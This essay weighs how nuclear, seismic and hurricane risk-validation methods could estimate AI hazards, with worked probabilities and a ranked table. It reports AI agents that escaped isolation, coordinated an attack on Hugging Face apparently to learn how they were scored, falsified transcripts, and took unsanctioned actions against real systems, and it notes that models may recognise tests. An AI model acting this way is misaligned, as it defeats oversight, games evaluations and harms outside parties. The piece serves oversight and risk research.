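In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 that it meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at learning how OpenAI scored the test.

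The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would score such an event by the chance that it would have ended in catastrophe, given what had already gone wrong. The actions of the 700 agents should count as one event, because they had a common cause and the agents worked together, much as one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Analysts would also have to define the catastrophe, for example as agents causing more than $1 billion of damage outside the company.

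They would then list the barriers that remained. As an invented example, suppose there was a 20% chance that nobody would notice in time, a 5% chance that OpenAI could not stop the agents, and a 2% chance that agents in this position would pursue something that required great damage. The score is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000. But a company that has not noticed an attack will struggle to stop it. If the second figure is really 50%, the score becomes 1 in 500. If the fairly harmless aim was mostly luck and the third figure should be 20%, it becomes 1 in 50. No AI company has published a model of its barriers that would settle which of these scores is closest.

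Still, the exercise would make people say what they mean by luck. One of the investigators called the incident a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly by luck. Both are informal precursor judgments, and scoring them would give others numbers to dispute.

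METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) instead rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. These two scales describe the agent's conduct and do not replace a conditional probability, because an agent could rate highly on both in a sealed test that could not have harmed anyone.

Precursor rates also need a denominator. The UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking task 43 times with internet access, and in nine runs the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. These rates, about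 one in five and one in 47,000, differ by almost a factor of 10,000 because the models, tasks and transcripts counted were different.

The first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A useful rate would divide the four cases by the number of runs in which a model had both a hacking task and an open connection. Dividing by 481 million would be meaningless because most of those runs probably had no way to reach a real system.

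Nuclear analysts also score faults that go unnoticed until an inspector finds them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists one possible counterpart from the August report: unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An analyst could score such agents the same way if anyone could estimate the added risk.

Fewer observed precursors would not necessarily mean lower risk. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former Exxon engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones, which nobody notices until an emergency. Training a model to pass tests for deception may also teach it to deceive more skilfully, turning evident failures into hidden ones.

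Reactor owners have to report their incidents, whereas OpenAI chose to invite METR to investigate. METR's investigators spent six days on the premises, and earlier incidents were out of scope. They wrote that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgments about drafting and redaction, although they stood by their findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for access to full transcripts, staff and the models themselves, and for searches of training data to show how often similar incidents occurred there. Such searches could supply the missing denominators for incident rates, but reporting would have to be compulsory for the rates to be comparable between companies.

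### Survival without a record of exposure

Capable AI models have been public for years and nobody has used one to kill thousands of people, which some people find reassuring. This is the same kind of evidence as a precariously balanced rock that is still standing. The rock helps seismologists limit their estimates of past shaking if they know how long it has stood there and how easily it would topple, but nobody has measured the equivalents for AI.

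For AI, the record of exposure would be the number of serious attempts made with a given model, along with the skill and resources of the people who made them. Fragility would be the chance that such an attempt succeeds. If ten attempts all failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%, but this bound can't be calculated if the number of attempts is unknown.

Companies hold part of this record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. A log of such attempts, with experts' estimates of how far each person would have got, would be a reasonable start. However, a blocked attempt mainly tests the safeguard that blocked it, and does not show whether the person would have succeeded with the model's help. The company also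 cannot log people who use another firm's model.

The record of survival also goes out of date quickly, because the release of a more capable model immediately makes the world more fragile. A balanced rock, by contrast, may have kept its shape for 20,000 years. Developers also have an incentive to give survival too much weight, because it can only lower an estimate of danger.

### Cyber ranges, human trials and recorded earthquakes

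A cyber range is a replica of a computer network that evaluators let people or AI agents attack. Seismologists trust their simulations partly because those simulations have reproduced recorded earthquakes, and evaluators could test a range in a similar way. They could rebuild the network from a well-documented attack, give skilled people the tools of that time, and check whether those people get as far and as fast as the real attackers did. The range is too easy if they do much better than the real attackers.

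The choice of attacks to recreate matters because successful attacks leave better records than failed ones. A cyber range on which every attack succeeds would reproduce all the successes, so evaluators would also need to rebuild some networks that withstood attack. They should also fix the range's settings before running the attacks.

Human-uplift trials measure how much better people perform a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for one, with AI than without it. Both groups face the same artificial conditions, so some of the resulting errors cancel out. But the trials need many participants. If AI doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 50 people in each group would miss the effect about 70% of the time at the usual standard of significance. Volunteers may also differ from real attackers in skill and persistence, and there is no recorded AI-assisted biological attack for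 a trial to reproduce.

Unlike an earthquake fault, an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test, and it can interfere with the measurements. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

A test also cannot put an upper limit on a model's capabilities if the model does too well on it. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not set an upper limit, and concluded that it needed more hard tasks (METR, 2026). Until evaluators have such tasks, they will get ranges with no upper limit, which can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

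### Small incidents and mass harm

To extrapolate from small terrorist attacks to large ones, statisticians need hundreds of events measured on a single scale and a reason to think that the same mechanism produces small and large attacks. AI incidents do not yet meet either condition.

The usual standard error of a power law's exponent is (α − 1)/√n, where α is the exponent and n is the number of events. With 994 attacks and an exponent of 2.4, that is about 0.04. With Anthropic's four incidents and the same exponent, it would be 0.7, even if the incidents had a common measure of size. If the exponent were one standard error lower, at 1.7, about 1 in 126 incidents above the threshold would be at least 1,000 times the threshold. If it were one standard error higher, at 3.1, about 1 in 2 million would be.

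More incidents would narrow that range but would not mean that small incidents and catastrophes have the same causes. All four of Anthropic's cases happened because the same partner's tests were mistakenly open to the internet, which has little to do with how someone might make a biological weapon. The Hugging Face attack grew large because hundreds of agents cooperated, so records of agents acting alone would have been little help in predicting it.

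Extrapolating from smaller losses to larger ones is more reasonable within one kind of crime. Ransomware gangs already attack companies of many sizes, and an AI system might help with small and large attacks in similar ways. Analysts could fit a tail distribution to losses from these attacks and use it to estimate somewhat larger ones. They should stop well short of the losses from a regional blackout, because attackers would need different skills to cause one and might have different motives.

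### Rival tests that measure different things

Disagreement between hurricane models is informative because the models all estimate the same thing, such as the yearly loss on a particular set of houses. But two AI tests in the same field may measure different abilities, and Touzet and colleagues note that even a single benchmark probably reflects several abilities. If a model does well on hacking puzzles and badly on real software flaws, both results may be correct.

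Agreement among benchmarks is also hard to interpret. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). If 212 measurements of one ability had errors with an average correlation of 0.5, they would provide only about as much information as two independent measurements. Some shared error is likely because models train on much of the same public text that test designers draw on.

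A proper comparison would begin by defining the quantity to be measured, for example the chance that a novice using a given model takes control of a specified network within a week. Two teams would then design tests of it without seeing each other's work. If their results differed widely, at least one test would have a problem, but even if the results were close, both teams could have made the same mistake about real networks.

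### Certificates and the pace of releases

Florida's approvals of hurricane models last for years, which is reasonable because hurricanes and houses change slowly. METR published its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 just 12 weeks apart, on 9 June and 1 September 2026. At that pace, a two-year approval would span eight or nine releases. Jurkovic and colleagues' review of the July models appeared on 20 October, seven weeks after METR had evaluated a successor.

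An AI certificate would therefore have to apply to one model with its particular tools and safeguards, and lapse when the developer changes any of them. A short check like Florida's for software updates could avoid a full review every time. The developer would rerun a fixed set of tests, and a higher score would trigger the full review. As in Florida, reviewers should also compare each version with a fixed baseline, so that small increases do not add up unnoticed.

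Such checks take time and access. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. Florida's reviewers, by contrast, work under rules that the vendor did not write. Even with equally strict rules, an AI certificate could cover only how well evaluators designed and ran their tests.

### Whether AI changes too fast

One could object that borrowing these validation practices is pointless because AI systems change too quickly. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. The developer may have replaced a system by the time evaluators have measured its success rate, checked a simulation or finished a review.

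Touzet and colleagues reply that risk models should be updated continually as new test results and incidents come in. METR already does something similar. It could not find the limits of Mythos 5 directly, so it checked whether the results fitted the trend from earlier models and judged that they roughly did. This comparison works while progress is steady, but Anthropic warns in its report that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

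Much of what evaluators measure does not change with each AI model. The layout of company networks, the time defenders take to respond and the success rates of people without AI all change more slowly than AI models do. Evaluators can keep those measurements and repeat only the part that involves the new AI model, much as CyberShake replaced one part of a hazard calculation and kept the rest.

The objection is strongest against survival records and tail estimates, which need long experience under stable conditions. Independent review is least affected, because a reviewer can find a bad argument in days. When a check takes longer than the gap between releases, developers can also wait for the result before releasing the next model.

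The table ranks the practices by how well AI hazard proxies meet their conditions. The third and fourth places could easily be reversed.

| Rank | Practice | What makes it informative | How well AI tests meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent review | Reviewers can rework the argument and publish their reasons | Fairly well: reviewers have found real weaknesses, but companies control access and redact evidence |
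| 2 | Component data | Frequent trials, and a known relation between the parts | Fairly well for cyberattacks: evaluators can repeat each step and measure dependence with full runs |
| 3 | Precursors | Complete reports and a model of the remaining barriers | Partly: serious incidents exist, but reporting is patchy and the barrier probabilities are guesses |
| 4 | Simulation | Success in reproducing real events without adjustment | Partly: documented cyberattacks could serve, but there are no comparable biological attacks, and models may recognise tests |
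| 5 | Certification | Stable systems, public standards and compulsory access | Partly: reviewers could certify test procedures, but approvals would lapse within months |
| 6 | Rival tests | Separate estimates of the same quantity | Poorly: most tests measure different abilities and may share errors |
| 7 | Survival evidence | Known exposure and fragility | Poorly: nobody knows how many serious attempts there have been, and each new model changes the odds |
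| 8 | Tail extrapolation | Many events of different sizes with one mechanism | Very poorly: there are few incidents, no common scale and probably several mechanisms |
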